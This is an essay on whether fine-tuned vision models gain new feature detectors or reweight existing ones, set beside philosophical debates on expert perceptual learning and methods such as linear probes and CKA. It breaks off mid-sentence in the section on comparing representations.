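# Whether fine-tuned vision models form new categories or reweight features they already have

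## The question and the ideas it needs

Fine-tuning means training a neural network further on a narrower task than the one it first learned. In computer vision, engineers ordinarily make a specialist model by taking a base model, already trained on a large and general collection of photographs, and training it further on birds, chest X-rays or satellite images. The specialist usually beats the base model in its field, often by a wide margin, but it is much less clear what changed inside the network. The extra training may have produced categories that the network did not represent before, or it may have put existing features to new use. Psychologists and philosophers have long asked the same question about radiologists and birdwatchers.

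In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) further trained CLIP, a general model of images and their captions, on 214 million images of living organisms so that it would tell species apart. They tested CLIP and the resulting model, BioCLIP 2, on NABirds, a collection of North American bird photographs on which random guessing scores 0.2%. Given one labelled photograph of each species, CLIP identified 42.7% of the test birds correctly and BioCLIP 2 identified 82.4%. With five per species, the scores rose to 68.2% and 92.4%.

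Several changes could explain a jump like that. The simplest is a new readout, the final step that turns a network's features into a decision. CLIP's features may already have captured wing bars and the curve of a bill, and training may only have adjusted how much each counts towards each species. Training may also have changed the gain, so that the same useful features respond more strongly and the useless ones more weakly. Both of these changes are reweighting. Alternatively, training may have changed what the units (artificial neurons) detect. A unit that used to respond to any stripes may now respond only to the stripe over a sparrow's eye, which is retuning, or a unit may now respond to something that nothing in the base model tracked.

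Accuracy alone does not settle which of these happened, but it narrows the possibilities a little. One photograph per species is very little data for fitting a readout, so most of the one-photograph improvement must come from how the further-trained model arranges its images. Reweighting existing features would be enough to produce it. If CLIP encoded plumage weakly, and foliage and pose strongly, then strengthening plumage and weakening foliage would bring photographs of one species closer together without any new detector. Gu and colleagues also found that BioCLIP 2 arranges Darwin's finches in order of beak size, an order they did not see in CLIP. Either a new detector or reweighting could explain that finding too.

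Claiming that fine-tuning created a bird category requires first showing that the base model lacked it. CLIP could already identify many bird species before fine-tuning. Given only species names and no example photographs, it scored 66.5% on NABirds (BioCLIP 2 reached 74.9%). Models are also often trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before they are fine-tuned. According to *Exploring Visual Engagement Signals for Representation Learning* (2021), 59 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are birds, and some of them overlap with the species in a standard bird benchmark.

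### From pixels to a decision

A vision network receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three colour values for each pixel, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output by multiplying by weights, adding, and applying a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights.

In a convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, a layer slides small grids of weights, or filters, across its input. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer slides its own filters across those maps, so it can respond to arrangements of edges. Pooling steps keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps and discards exact positions. Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *Bird Species Categorization Using Pose Normalized Deep Convolutional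 Nets*, built an early bird classifier on an eight-layer network of this kind. They described its layers as progressing from low-level to high-level features, where the later convolutional layers can capture parts that change shape and the last layers capture which things occur together. They got their best results by applying lower layers to crops aligned to the bird's pose and higher layers to the unaligned image. Whether a network "has" a feature therefore depends on the layer, since information that is easy to recover at one depth may be gone two layers later.

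A vision transformer, the design used in *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022), reaches its decision differently. The network cuts the image into patches of fixed size and turns each into a token, a list of numbers (768 in the common ViT-Base model) that also encodes the patch's position. It adds one more token, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. It computes the weights from the tokens themselves, so the token for a patch showing a bill can draw on the token for a patch showing an eye. A small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the readout uses only the class token to compute a probability for each class.

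Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, put both designs into one notation. An encoder *f*, or backbone, maps an image *x* to features *z*, and a head *h* maps the features to a prediction, so that the prediction is *h*(*f*(*x*)). The head is very often linear. Its score for a class is then

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the responses of the last layer, the w's are that class's own weights and b is a constant. The class with the highest score wins. A new readout changes the w's and leaves every z alone. A change of gain multiplies some of the z's by a constant, and a retuned or new detector makes a z into a different function of the image. The formula also brings out an awkward fact: doubling z₁ and doubling w₁ have exactly the same effect on the score. At the last layer, then, gain and readout are hard to tell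 apart by behaviour. Deeper inside the network they come apart, because a stronger response there passes through nonlinear steps before it reaches the readout. (None of this requires one unit per feature. A unit may respond to several features, and the network may spread one feature over many units.)

CLIP has an unusual readout, built from text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced it as a model trained from scratch on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training makes the two encodings more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched pairs. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a house wren", encodes the texts and the image, and picks the class whose encoded text is nearest to the encoded image.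 This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. The encoded texts serve as the w's of an ordinary classifier, so a user can change the readout by writing different texts, without changing the image features.

### Ways of adapting a trained network

Current practice still resembles the method Branson and colleagues used. They took a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and replaced its 1,000-class output layer with a randomly initialised layer for the 200 species in CUB-200-2011, a benchmark of 11,788 bird photographs. In one version, they trained the whole network at once, with a learning rate ten times higher for the new layer. In another, they first trained only the new layer, keeping the old weights fixed, and then trained all the weights together. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) follows these two phases and explains that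 a random output layer would otherwise send large corrections back through the network and disturb the pretrained features before the output layer had settled.

Stopping after the frozen phase gives a linear probe, which is a readout trained on fixed features. Training all the weights is full fine-tuning. Many partial methods lie in between, such as training only the last few layers or inserting small new modules. In prompt-based adaptation, Jia and colleagues keep every weight of a vision transformer fixed, add a few extra tokens to its input, and train those tokens along with a new linear readout. In the deep version, they add new tokens at every layer. Fifty tokens per layer add 0.46 million parameters, about half a percent of the number in ViT-Base. Xiao and colleagues also count methods that alter the pixels as prompt-based adaptation.

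Jia and colleagues compared these options on birds, starting from a ViT-Base model that had trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger edition of ImageNet.

| What training may change | CUB-200-2011 | NABirds |
|---|---|---|
| Readout only | 85.3% | 75.9% |
| All weights | 87.3% | 82.7% |
| Prompt tokens at every layer, plus readout | 88.5% | 84.2% |

On CUB, a new readout over untouched features scores two points below full fine-tuning, so nearly all of what the task needs was already there in a form that a weighted sum could use. On NABirds, the gap is almost seven points. Adding prompts closes that gap and slightly surpasses full fine-tuning, without changing the base model's weights. But prompt tokens take part in self-attention at every layer, so they change the features that the network computes from an image. The result therefore doesn't show that the base model already had every feature the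 task needed and that the prompts only selected among them. Whether prompts amplify old features or assemble new ones has to be measured.

### Perceptual learning in people

The human side of the question is called perceptual learning. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson defined it in 1963 as a "relatively permanent and consistent change in the perception of a stimulus array" that follows practice or experience with that array. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) breaks the definition into three conditions. The change must last, which excludes the waterfall illusion, where rocks seem to move for some seconds after a person stares at falling water. It must be a change in perception, so coming to believe that a symphony movement is a scherzo does not count if the music sounds the same as before. It must also come from practice or experience, which excludes laser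 eye surgery. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Perceptual Learning* point out that Gibson's own examples include chick sexing and reading X-rays. The definition therefore also covers practice on one set of cases that changes how a person sees new, similar ones.

In *Perceptual Learning*, Robert Goldstone (1998) sorted the known cases into four processes. In attentional weighting, people learn to attend more to the features that matter for a task and less to the rest. Expert fencers, for example, attend more to an opponent's upper trunk, while beginners attend more to the upper legs. In differentiation, people learn to tell apart things that once seemed alike. Gibson imagined a researcher who runs experiments on goats, finds them identical at first, and after a few months can spot a particular animal in the herd from far away. The philosopher Kevin Connolly retells the case in *Do Experts Really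 Perceive the World Differently from Non-Experts?*. Unitization instead fuses parts into one unit, as when a practised reader sees a written word as a whole rather than as a row of letters. In stimulus imprinting, repeated exposure builds a specialised detector for a stimulus or a part of one, whether or not the person ever saw it as separate pieces. For example, some cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a region late in the visual pathway, respond more strongly to familiar faces.

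Attentional weighting is clearly reweighting, since the fencer could see the trunk all along. Imprinting and unitization add a new detector or unit. Differentiation is harder to place. Goldstone and Byrge's 2015 chapter, *Perceptual Learning*, grouped it with unitization as a process that creates perceptual units. But Goldstone's 1998 review of the same title lists several mechanisms for differentiation, and some of them create nothing new. For example, people who practise the vernier task, judging whether one line sits slightly above or below another, can learn to resolve offsets finer than the spacing between the receptors in the eye. Computational models explain this improvement by changing the weights between existing cells and the units that deliver the judgement, so that the most informative cells count for more. In a vision network, that would be a new readout. In another mechanism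 on Goldstone's list, a cell comes to respond to a narrower range of inputs, which makes it a retuned detector. The researcher's new ability to tell his goats apart is compatible with either mechanism.

A large gain in skill may not need a change in perception. Goldstone describes an experiment by Biederman and Shiffrar in which students with no experience read a short page of instructions about shape and then sorted photographs of day-old chicks by sex nearly as well as expert sorters. On one interpretation, which he reports without adopting, the students could already see the relevant features, and the instructions only linked those features to the labels "male" and "female".

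The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites some neural network models of human learning that create new perceptual components and others that weight existing ones. Philosophers dispute whether experts come to perceive an object's kind, such as pine tree, or only perceive its colours and shapes differently.

### Why the answer matters

The answer determines how much earlier work still applies when someone inspects a fine-tuned model. Researchers can spend a lot of effort learning what the units and features of a base model respond to, and they would like to reuse the results on every model fine-tuned from it. If fine-tuning has only replaced the readout, the old descriptions hold exactly and only the new weights need study. If it has changed gains, the descriptions still hold, but a feature that hardly mattered in the base model may now dominate. Retuned and new detectors cause more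 trouble, because a unit described as a stripe detector may respond to something much narrower after training, and a new feature has no earlier description. The old tools would still return labels, but some would be wrong.

The answer also bears on what a model may lose. An engineer can remove a new readout or a set of prompts and recover the base model intact. Full fine-tuning overwrites the weights, and Xiao and colleagues list the erosion of pretrained knowledge among its risks. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* reports that little changes in the frozen phase, when most images are either learned or not, but that once the whole network is being trained, the model can misclassify images from the new task that it had classified correctly.

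However, a model trained extensively on species labels can keep differences within a species, such as those between young and adult or male and female, even though the labels carry no information about them. Gu and colleagues found that BioCLIP 2 represents these differences along directions in its feature space roughly perpendicular to the ones that separate species, and that the variants became easier to separate as the training set grew.

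## Do experts see new categories, or attend better to old features?

Philosophers have debated the human version of this question since the mid-2000s, as a dispute about which properties people can perceive. All sides accept that people see low-level properties such as colour, shape and motion. Conservatives think people see only these, while liberals think people can also see high-level properties, including kinds such as being a pine tree or a wren. Sacchi (2026), in *Against the Conceptualist Argument against Sensory Liberalism*, treats these as the two main parties so far, but adds that a newer position has challenged how liberals describe the experience of a high-level property.

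Experts matter to this dispute because an expert and a novice can look at the same tree in the same light. If the tree looks different to the expert, a liberal can explain the difference by saying that the expert now sees the tree's kind. Conservatives usually explain it instead by attention, which is a form of reweighting.

### Siegel's pine trees

Susanna Siegel gave the best-known argument for the liberal side in a 2006 paper and a 2010 book, *The Contents of Visual Experience*. She imagines someone who has never seen a pine tree and takes a job cutting down all the pines in a mixed grove. Somebody points out which trees are pines. Over some weeks the worker gets better at telling them apart, until the pines stand out at a glance. Siegel thinks that they now look different to the worker. She calls the visual experience of the pines before learning E1 and the visual experience after learning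 E2. Each is one part of an overall experience, which may also include feelings and thoughts. Connolly, in *Perceptual Learning and the Contents of Perception*, quotes her four premises, which in plainer words are these:

- (0) What it is like to have the overall experience differs before and after learning.
- (1) If the overall experiences differ in that way, so do the visual experiences E1 and E2.
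- (2) If E1 and E2 differ in what they are like, they differ in content, meaning in what they represent.
- (3) If E1 and E2 differ in content, the difference concerns the kinds that they represent.

Siegel concludes that visual experience can represent kinds. Her phenomenal contrast argument ("phenomenal" refers to what an experience is like) is an argument to the best explanation, so each conditional premise has to be more plausible than a rival explanation. The rival to premise 1 is that the worker has only gained a feeling of familiarity, and the rival to premise 2 is that the look changed while the content stayed the same. Premise 3 has the most serious rivals, because E2 might represent something new to the worker that is not a kind.

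A critic could also reject the argument's starting point by denying that the trees look any different. The alternative explanation is that experts use background knowledge to pick out the relevant parts of what they see, and then identify the object in thought. Ransom (2019) argues against this explanation in *Perceptual learning for expertise*, and brain imaging also gives some reason to doubt it. *Do Experts Really Perceive the World Differently from Non-Experts?* describes a 2004 experiment in which Furmanski, Schluppeck and Engel trained people to detect a very faint stimulus tilted at 45 degrees. After training, the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, responded more strongly, but only to the trained stimulus. Researchers have found similar changes in bird experts looking at birds and dog experts looking at dogs.

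So training can change visual processing as well as later judgement. But a stronger response to something the brain already detected is a change in gain. The imaging results therefore support the claim that vision changes, but not that it comes to represent categories.

### Attention before recognition

In a 2009 reply to Siegel, Richard Price suggested that after people learn to recognise pines, they start to attend to the features that distinguish pines from other trees, such as the colour or thickness of the bark. If he is right, the trees look different because attention has moved to other low-level properties, and premise 3 is false.

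Connolly keeps Price's explanation but reverses the order. He thinks the shift in attention comes before recognition and makes it possible. He takes the mechanism from the psychologists Goldstone, Landy and Brunel, who in 2011 called it "blind flailing" after the way infants learn to control their arms, which is by moving them at random and repeating the movements that happen to work more often.

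In Connolly's bird example, someone who cannot yet recognise wrens attends sometimes to the colour of the plumage and sometimes to the shape of the tail. If attending to plumage lets the person tell wrens from other birds, this way of attending is reinforced and the useless ones drop out. Connolly compares the process to natural selection. Learners notice that wrens look different, but usually not that their own attention has changed.

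Connolly thinks Siegel's story fits this model well. Somebody shows the worker which trees are pines but doesn't say what to look for. The change takes weeks, and the worker notices that the pines look different without knowing why. He says the same of people who learn to sex chicks.

The order matters because Siegel explains the pines' new look by the worker's new disposition to recognise them. On Price's account, recognition still comes first, so Siegel could keep that explanation. But on Connolly's account, a person can find the right pattern of attention by chance and see a wren just as someone who can recognise wrens does, before being able to recognise them. The disposition is therefore only one way to bring about the look.

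Connolly supports this by distinguishing an ability from a skill. A person who has never learned tennis might hit a proper backhand by accident while fending off a stream of balls. Connolly says this person already has the ability to hit a backhand, and practice turns it into a skill by making it consistently repeatable. On this view, learning to recognise wrens selects a way of attending that was already available and makes it repeatable, without adding a new ability to attend to wrens. In network terms, Connolly's learner reweights existing features without gaining new ones.

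His argument about timing is weaker than his explanation of the look. He assumes that a lucky first glance looks the same as a practised one, but cites no experiment comparing them. In Siegel's story, the worker's disposition and the salience of the trees both develop gradually, so neither has to come first. Also, a learner who finds a pattern of attention by blind flailing keeps it because it separates wrens from other birds. Some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends on what it was selected to track. On that view, the pattern might represent wrens after all.

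### When no single feature is enough

Attention looks sufficient in Connolly's examples because the bird can be identified largely by one property, such as plumage colour. Few bird species can be identified this way. Ransom (2020), in *Expert Knowledge by Perception*, therefore combines attentional weighting with stimulus imprinting. In her view, a feature's weight depends on how well it indicates the category. Eyes and face shape count heavily for barn owls, while legs, colour and beak count for blue herons. Imprinting then groups the weighted features and encodes the relations between them. A face, for example, requires eyes, a nose and a mouth in a particular arrangement. The resulting set of linked detectors can identify the object without help from thought.

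Ransom accepts much of Connolly's mechanism but rejects his conclusion. In *Attentional Weighting in Perceptual Learning* (2020), she argues that weighting is integral to how experts come to represent high-level properties in experience, rather than only directing them to useful evidence for a later judgement.

Whether she needs imprinting as well depends on the category. Reweighting can cope with many cases in which no single feature is decisive. If brown plumage, a short bill and a raised tail each make a wren somewhat more likely, a weighted sum can combine them. It fails when only a relation between features matters. Suppose that a bird's head may be striped or plain, its wings may be striped or plain, and the category contains exactly the birds whose head and wings match. Let x₁ be +1 for a striped head and −1 for a plain one, and let x₂ do the same for the wings. A weighted sum gives

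score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The two matching birds score b + (w₁ + w₂) and b − (w₁ + w₂), and the two mismatched birds score b + (w₁ − w₂) and b − (w₁ − w₂). Both pairs average b, so no choice of weights can put both matching birds above a threshold and both mismatched birds below it. The learner needs a feature that encodes whether the head and wings match, such as the product x₁x₂. Attending more to heads or to wings cannot supply that feature if attention only multiplies each by a fixed amount.

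Experiments rarely isolate a relation so cleanly. Burnston, in *Perceptual Learning, Categorical Perception, and Cognitive Permeation*, describes several in which people seem to learn dimensions made up of arrangements or correlations of simpler features. Gureckis and Goldstone, for example, blended four faces into a grid of intermediate faces, divided the grid into two categories with an arbitrary line, and told learners only whether each face was an "A" or a "B". In experiments of this type, faces in the same category came to seem more alike, and learners found it easier to sort new faces along the dimension they had practised. They were bad at saying what they had learned. Some reported that the faces in one category looked happier, which was far too vague to explain their accuracy.

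Burnston takes this as evidence of a new, higher-order dimension. That could be right, but the faces in such a grid change gradually in many respects at once, so reweighting existing facial features might be enough to sort them.

Another of Burnston's examples is harder to explain by reweighting. Folstein and colleagues showed people cartoon creatures in which certain parts tended to go together, such as particular wings with particular heads, and asked them only to judge how well centred each picture was. The viewers later learned new categories faster when those categories matched the earlier pairings. They must have stored something about which parts occurred together, which extra attention to wings or to heads would not explain. Burnston adds that this assumes the centring task kept people from forming beliefs about categories.

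An experiment by Goldstone (1994) gives some reason to doubt that people must already be able to pick out a feature before they can learn to use it. People ordinarily cannot attend to the brightness of a colour separately from its saturation (how vivid it is). Goldstone trained people to sort squares by one or the other, telling them only which category each square belonged to, and they began to separate the two dimensions. The effect was smaller than for brightness and size, which people can already attend to separately.

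If a learner has no way of attending to saturation alone, random changes in attention cannot single it out. These learners seem to have gained an ability, in Connolly's sense. That doesn't require a new detector, because if existing cells respond to different mixtures of brightness and saturation, reweighting those cells could separate the two.

### Gestalts as a middle position

Landers (2021), in *Specialized Visual Experiences*, offers an account between Siegel's and Connolly's. She thinks experts come to see gestalt properties, which are abstract arrangements of low-level properties. A gestalt allows variation, so two woodpeckers with slightly different proportions can both have the woodpecker gestalt, just as scarlet and maroon are both ways of being red. Experts acquire gestalts through unitization and through differentiation, which in her account splits a general gestalt, such as that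 of a bird, into more specific ones.

On this account the expert sees a gestalt that reliably goes with red-bellied woodpeckers, then identifies the bird by a quick unconscious inference or association. She doesn't see the property of being a red-bellied woodpecker. Landers allows that attentional weighting also happens, so some differences between experts and novices come from attention and others from gestalts.

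Her best evidence comes from Greebles, invented creatures with a few parts in a common arrangement. Gauthier and Tarr (1997) trained people on Greebles for an average of 3,240 trials, then asked them which of two pictures contained a named part of a particular Greeble. Trained people did better when the rest of the Greeble was arranged as they had learned it than when the experimenters had shifted its top parts by 15 degrees. Novices showed no such difference, and neither did trained people when the Greebles were upside down. Diamond and Carey (1986) found a related effect in dog experts, who were worse at recognising upside-down photographs of dogs than upright ones, while novices did equally well with both.

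The trained people must have used information about how the parts were arranged, because attending to each part separately wouldn't explain the Greeble result. But novices may have encoded the same spatial relations weakly and made little use of them. In that case, training strengthened a relational feature they already had.

Siegel had considered gestalts herself and thought they would fail, because a shape abstract enough for all pines to share would probably also fit other trees, just as a rough enough outline fits both guns and hair dryers. Landers replies that the gestalts differ in detail, since a gun has a trigger and a hair dryer has a wider outlet. She also considers the opposite worry, that flamingos, ostriches and sparrows are too varied to share one bird gestalt. She answers that there may be several bird gestalts, and that in any case her claim concerns the narrower categories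 experts use, whose members look more alike.

These replies are reasonable, but they make her account hard to test. Whenever experts can tell two kinds apart by sight, a defender can propose a more specific gestalt. Landers acknowledges the difficulty when she discusses adaptation, in which looking at one stimulus for some time changes how the next one looks. After people stare at an angry face, a neutral face looks more frightened. They could be seeing emotions, or the arrangements of eyebrows and eyes that go with emotions. She thinks it will be difficult to design an experiment that rules out gestalts.

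A defender of attention might answer that experts attend to the arrangement, but whether this helps depends on what such attention involves. Voltolini (2026), in *The Necessary and Jointly Sufficient Conditions for a Higher-level Property*, describes a grid of squares that people can see either as a diamond in front of a background or as a cross in front of a different one. Looking at two neighbouring squares reveals neither shape, so viewers have to attend to the whole grid, and the grouping appears as a result. They can spread their attention over the parts in this way without having already represented the arrangement, but they do seem to need that representation to direct attention to one arrangement rather than another, because attention cannot strengthen a signal that isn't there.

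In both cases the viewer ends up representing the arrangement, so anyone who explains expertise by attention to arrangements accepts most of Landers's account. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call these arrangements, or gestalts, low-level. Landers considers four ways of separating low-level from higher-level features, and three of them count gestalts as low-level. She notes that if gestalts are low-level, her account is a more specific version of Connolly's. Voltolini classifies them as higher-level because in an ambiguous figure, such as the one that can be seen as a vase or two faces, the organisation changes while the colours and shapes stay the same.

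### Twin Earth and recent replies

Voltolini accepts that learning changes what the worker sees, but he uses a thought experiment to argue that the new content is a gestalt, not a kind. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet with twin-pines, which look like pines but belong to a different natural kind. A novice moves, without noticing, from a forest on Earth to a matching forest on Twin Earth, where she learns to distinguish the twin-pines. She then returns to Earth, again without noticing, and the pines look to her as the twin-pines did. The property she now sees in the pines cannot be that of being a pine, because she learned to see it where there were no pines. It cannot be that of being a twin-pine either, because there are none on Earth and Voltolini assumes that she isn't under an illusion there. He concludes that she sees a "pineish Gestalt" common to pines and twin-pines.

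Siegel and another liberal, Tim Bayne, have answered arguments of this type by allowing that experiences can be alike in what they are like but differ in what they represent. The two forests could then look the same to her while she perceives different kinds in them. This reply protects the liberal position but weakens the phenomenal contrast argument, which uses a difference in what experiences are like as evidence about what they represent.

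Başoğlu (2026), in *Appearance-Profile Fixation and Twin-Earth Arguments against High-Levelism*, defends liberals in another way. He examines a version of the Twin Earth argument in which built environments on Twin Earth look the way natural ones do here, and vice versa. He argues that it relies on the unstated principle that experiences of two scenes with the same coarse look are also alike at the level where kinds and scene types would appear. Liberals already have reasons to reject that principle. For example, they think the experience of a Mooney face, a picture made of black and white blotches, changes when the viewer suddenly sees a face in it, although the coarse look stays the same.

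Başoğlu adds a case in which realistic plastic replicas replace every pine in a tree expert's surroundings. Someone tells her, and in time she comes to see the replicas as fake pines. A liberal should say that her experience has changed even though the trees have the same coarse look. A conservative can reply that only her judgement has changed, and a gestalt theorist can explain the Mooney face as a new grouping. Başoğlu shows that this version of the Twin Earth argument needs a premise that liberals can reject, but he does not claim to show that people perceive kinds. His objection is weaker against Voltolini's version, in which one person moves between planets without changing internally.

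Liberals have also tried to explain what seeing a kind would be like. According to Başoğlu's summary, Ashby (2025) compares it to seeing a partly hidden object as complete. On this view, when someone sees something as a dog, perception fills in a stereotype of dogs, including features and behaviour not on display. Berger and Rosenthal (2025) hold that perception involves concepts as well as sensory qualities. They think the main objection is that beliefs affect perception less than one would expect if perception had conceptual content, and argue that their account can explain why.

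### Whether beliefs reshape perception

What experts come to represent and what causes the change are separate questions. Dustin Stokes agrees with Landers that experts can see gestalts, at least in art, but he thinks knowledge helps produce some perceptual expertise. He and Vincent Bergeron argued that evolution could have given people a capacity to see faces but not one to see the Pink Panther or the Coca-Cola logo. If perception lacks the resources to distinguish such categories, beliefs about them may supply those resources. Philosophers call this influence of belief on perception cognitive penetration, or cognitive permeation.

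Burnston argues that beliefs cannot specify what perceptual learning produces, because an instruction helps a learner only if it refers to something the learner can already see, and perceptual learning lets the learner see something new. He cites an experiment in which Sowden and colleagues told novices that abnormalities in X-ray images appear as dots. People who practised on bright dots became better at detecting faint bright dots but not dark ones, and people who practised on dark dots improved only on dark ones. Both groups held the same belief, but they acquired different sensitivities because they had practised on different images. In Burnston's view, beliefs direct people to the right examples, and practice on those examples changes their perception. He takes no position on whether what they learn to see counts as a high-level property.

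Stokes supports his view with a study in which Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg (2005) trained 21 people who knew little about birds. Ten learned to name owls by species and wading birds only as "wading bird", and the other eleven learned the reverse. In later matching tests, both groups did better with the birds they had learned by species. Stokes takes this to show that merely seeing the birds was not enough.

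Ransom replies that the labels may only have sped up learning. Someone who places a viceroy butterfly next to a monarch will learn to tell them apart sooner, even without knowing in advance how they differ. In the first test after training, people also improved somewhat with the birds they had learned only by the broad label, which fits her claim that longer exposure would eventually have had the same effect but doesn't confirm it. She also cites an experiment in which people judged only the orientation of invented objects called ziggerins, without being told that shape mattered, and still became better at telling their shapes apart. Her argument that beliefs aren't necessary for such learning is therefore stronger than her argument that labels make no lasting difference to what people learn.

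### Experience and representation

Siegel's first two premises are about what it is like to see a pine, so evidence from artificial networks cannot settle them. A researcher could measure every response in a vision model before and after training without learning whether pines look different to a person who has learned to recognise them, or whether the model has any visual experience at all. Landers makes a related distinction for people. Her account concerns conscious visual experience, and she does not assume that the visual system as a whole represents the same properties.

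The question of what a system represents does apply to networks, because it can be asked without mentioning experience. Networks can be used to test whether reweighting is sufficient. If a readout trained on fixed features could identify birds as well as a fully fine-tuned model does, then differences in weighting would be enough for expert performance on those birds, as Connolly's explanation requires. The readout that Jia and colleagues trained came close to matching full fine-tuning on CUB-200-2011 but not on NABirds. Even an exact match would not show that people learn in the same way, since their visual systems may start with different features and may not learn in the simplest way available.

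Networks are less useful for deciding whether experts perceive a kind, such as pine, or a gestalt, the overall look of a pine. A model trained on photographs of pines will respond identically to photographs of real and plastic pines if the pixels are identical. Whether its response represents pines or only their look depends on a theory of representation, which measuring the model's units can't provide. Researchers can still find out whether a given readout could have separated pines from other trees before training, and at which layer.

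## How to tell a new category from a reweighted feature

Suppose one layer of a vision model encodes two features of a bird, a striped head (*a*) and a yellow wing (*b*), each with the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. The category of birds that have exactly one of these features is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of *a* and *b*. This example is artificial, but it is small enough to check by hand and includes most of the difficulties in telling new features from reweighted ones.

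A linear readout accepts a bird when w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero. No choice of weights gets all four cases right because, as with the birds whose head and wings had to match, the scores of the two kinds of member add up to the same total as those of the two kinds of non-member. The readout can get three cases right. For example, a + b − 0.5 is wrong only about birds with both features. According to *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course on neural networks, XOR, the function this category requires, is the simplest true-or-false function that a network with a single layer of weights cannot compute.

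Adding one more unit solves the problem. ReLU, a nonlinear function common in vision networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit ReLU(a + b − 1) responds only to birds with both features. A readout can then subtract twice that response from a + b.

| a | b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) | In the category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
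| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

If fine-tuning adds this unit, a linear readout at the unit's layer can separate a category that it could not separate before, so the unit looks like a new feature at that layer. Relative to the layer below, training has only combined two old features, because the unit is a weighted sum of a and b with a constant of −1 and a threshold at zero.

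A change of gain can have the same effect. Suppose the base model already contains the unit, but a and b respond with a strength of 0.4 instead of 1. Their sum never exceeds 0.8, so the unit does not respond to any bird. If fine-tuning raises both responses to 1 and changes nothing else, the unit starts to respond to birds with both features. Reweighting at one layer has then made the category linearly readable at the next layer, where it was not before.

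Any claim that training created a feature has to name a layer and a kind of readout. Without a limit on the readout, almost nothing would count as new. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, and a readout that flexible could detect wrens from raw pixels. If only single units counted as readouts, features would seem to appear whenever training moved information from one unit to another. A linear readout is a reasonable choice between these extremes because most vision models make their final decision with one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition, so whether a model represents a feature linearly depends on where in the model one looks and exactly how one defines the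 feature.

### Reading the category out of the base model

The most direct test is to fit a linear probe to the base model's responses at the chosen layer and measure its accuracy on new images. If this probe does as well as one fitted to the same layer of the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning did not have to create the distinction there. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that classes become steadily easier to separate with depth. A probe can therefore fail at a middle layer of the base model even when the last layer already separates the classes.

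A probe can succeed even when training has not formed a new category. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) describes small networks, trained on synthetic data, in which probes on the hidden layers were perfectly accurate before training, when the weights were still random. Training did not change the probes' accuracy.

Large vision models show a milder version of this. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) tested DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels, on cartoon scenes with people and animals in known positions. A linear probe accounted for 88% of the variation in those positions. A probe on the same architecture with random weights accounted for 33%, or 66% with tuned settings. So pretraining helped, especially in locating the small animals, but a good part of the probe's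 success came from having many varied features to combine.

If a linear probe can find wrens in the base model, then by the linear standard the distinction isn't new at that layer. But the probe doesn't show whether the base model used the distinction, or how much of its representation the distinction took up. To measure the latter, Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the prediction and calculated how much of the variation in the model's features the positions could explain. They explained 18% for DINOv3 and 2% for the random network. In a simulation, the researchers also trained two networks whose training differed only in a penalty on large weights. A probe could recover the relevant quantities perfectly from both, but those quantities explained 99% of the variation in one network and 78% in the other. Fine-tuning could likewise make a feature far more prominent without changing a probe's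 accuracy.

A probe can also fail when the base model does encode the feature, but too weakly for the probe to find. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they fit a probe, to keep it from memorising its examples. If a feature responds a tenth as strongly, the probe needs a weight ten times as large, and a penalty on squared weights becomes a hundred times as large. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network in which a probe could read both a single feature and an exclusive-or of two features, but the exclusive-or needed much larger weights, so the usual penalties would favour the single feature. Researchers should repeat a failed probe with more images and a weaker penalty before concluding that the base model lacks a distinction. If the model encodes the distinction weakly, the gap in probe accuracy between it and the fine-tuned model should close.

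A probe might be able to read the exactly-one category even in a base model whose training didn't require it. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online discussion about language models, participants tried to explain why linear probes could recover exclusive-ors of unrelated properties, such as whether a text contained "true" and whether it contained "banana". One suggested explanation was interference, in which a model computes one property slightly differently when another is present, leaving a trace that a probe can detect. Some participants expected such by-products to be faint compared with the features a model needs. If fine-tuning strengthened one of them until the model relied on it, the linear standard would count the result as reweighting, although it would look like a new category to anyone studying the model's behaviour.

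### Comparing how two models arrange images

Unlike a probe, representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, doesn't need labels for a particular category. A researcher shows the same images to two systems, records how similar each system's responses are for every pair of images in a square table, and compares the two tables. The tables are the same size whatever the systems are made of, so neuroscientists can use them to compare two brain areas, two species, or a brain and a neural network.

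Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a closely related score for neural networks, centered kernel alignment or CKA. Let X hold the base model's responses, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the fine-tuned model's responses to the same images. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

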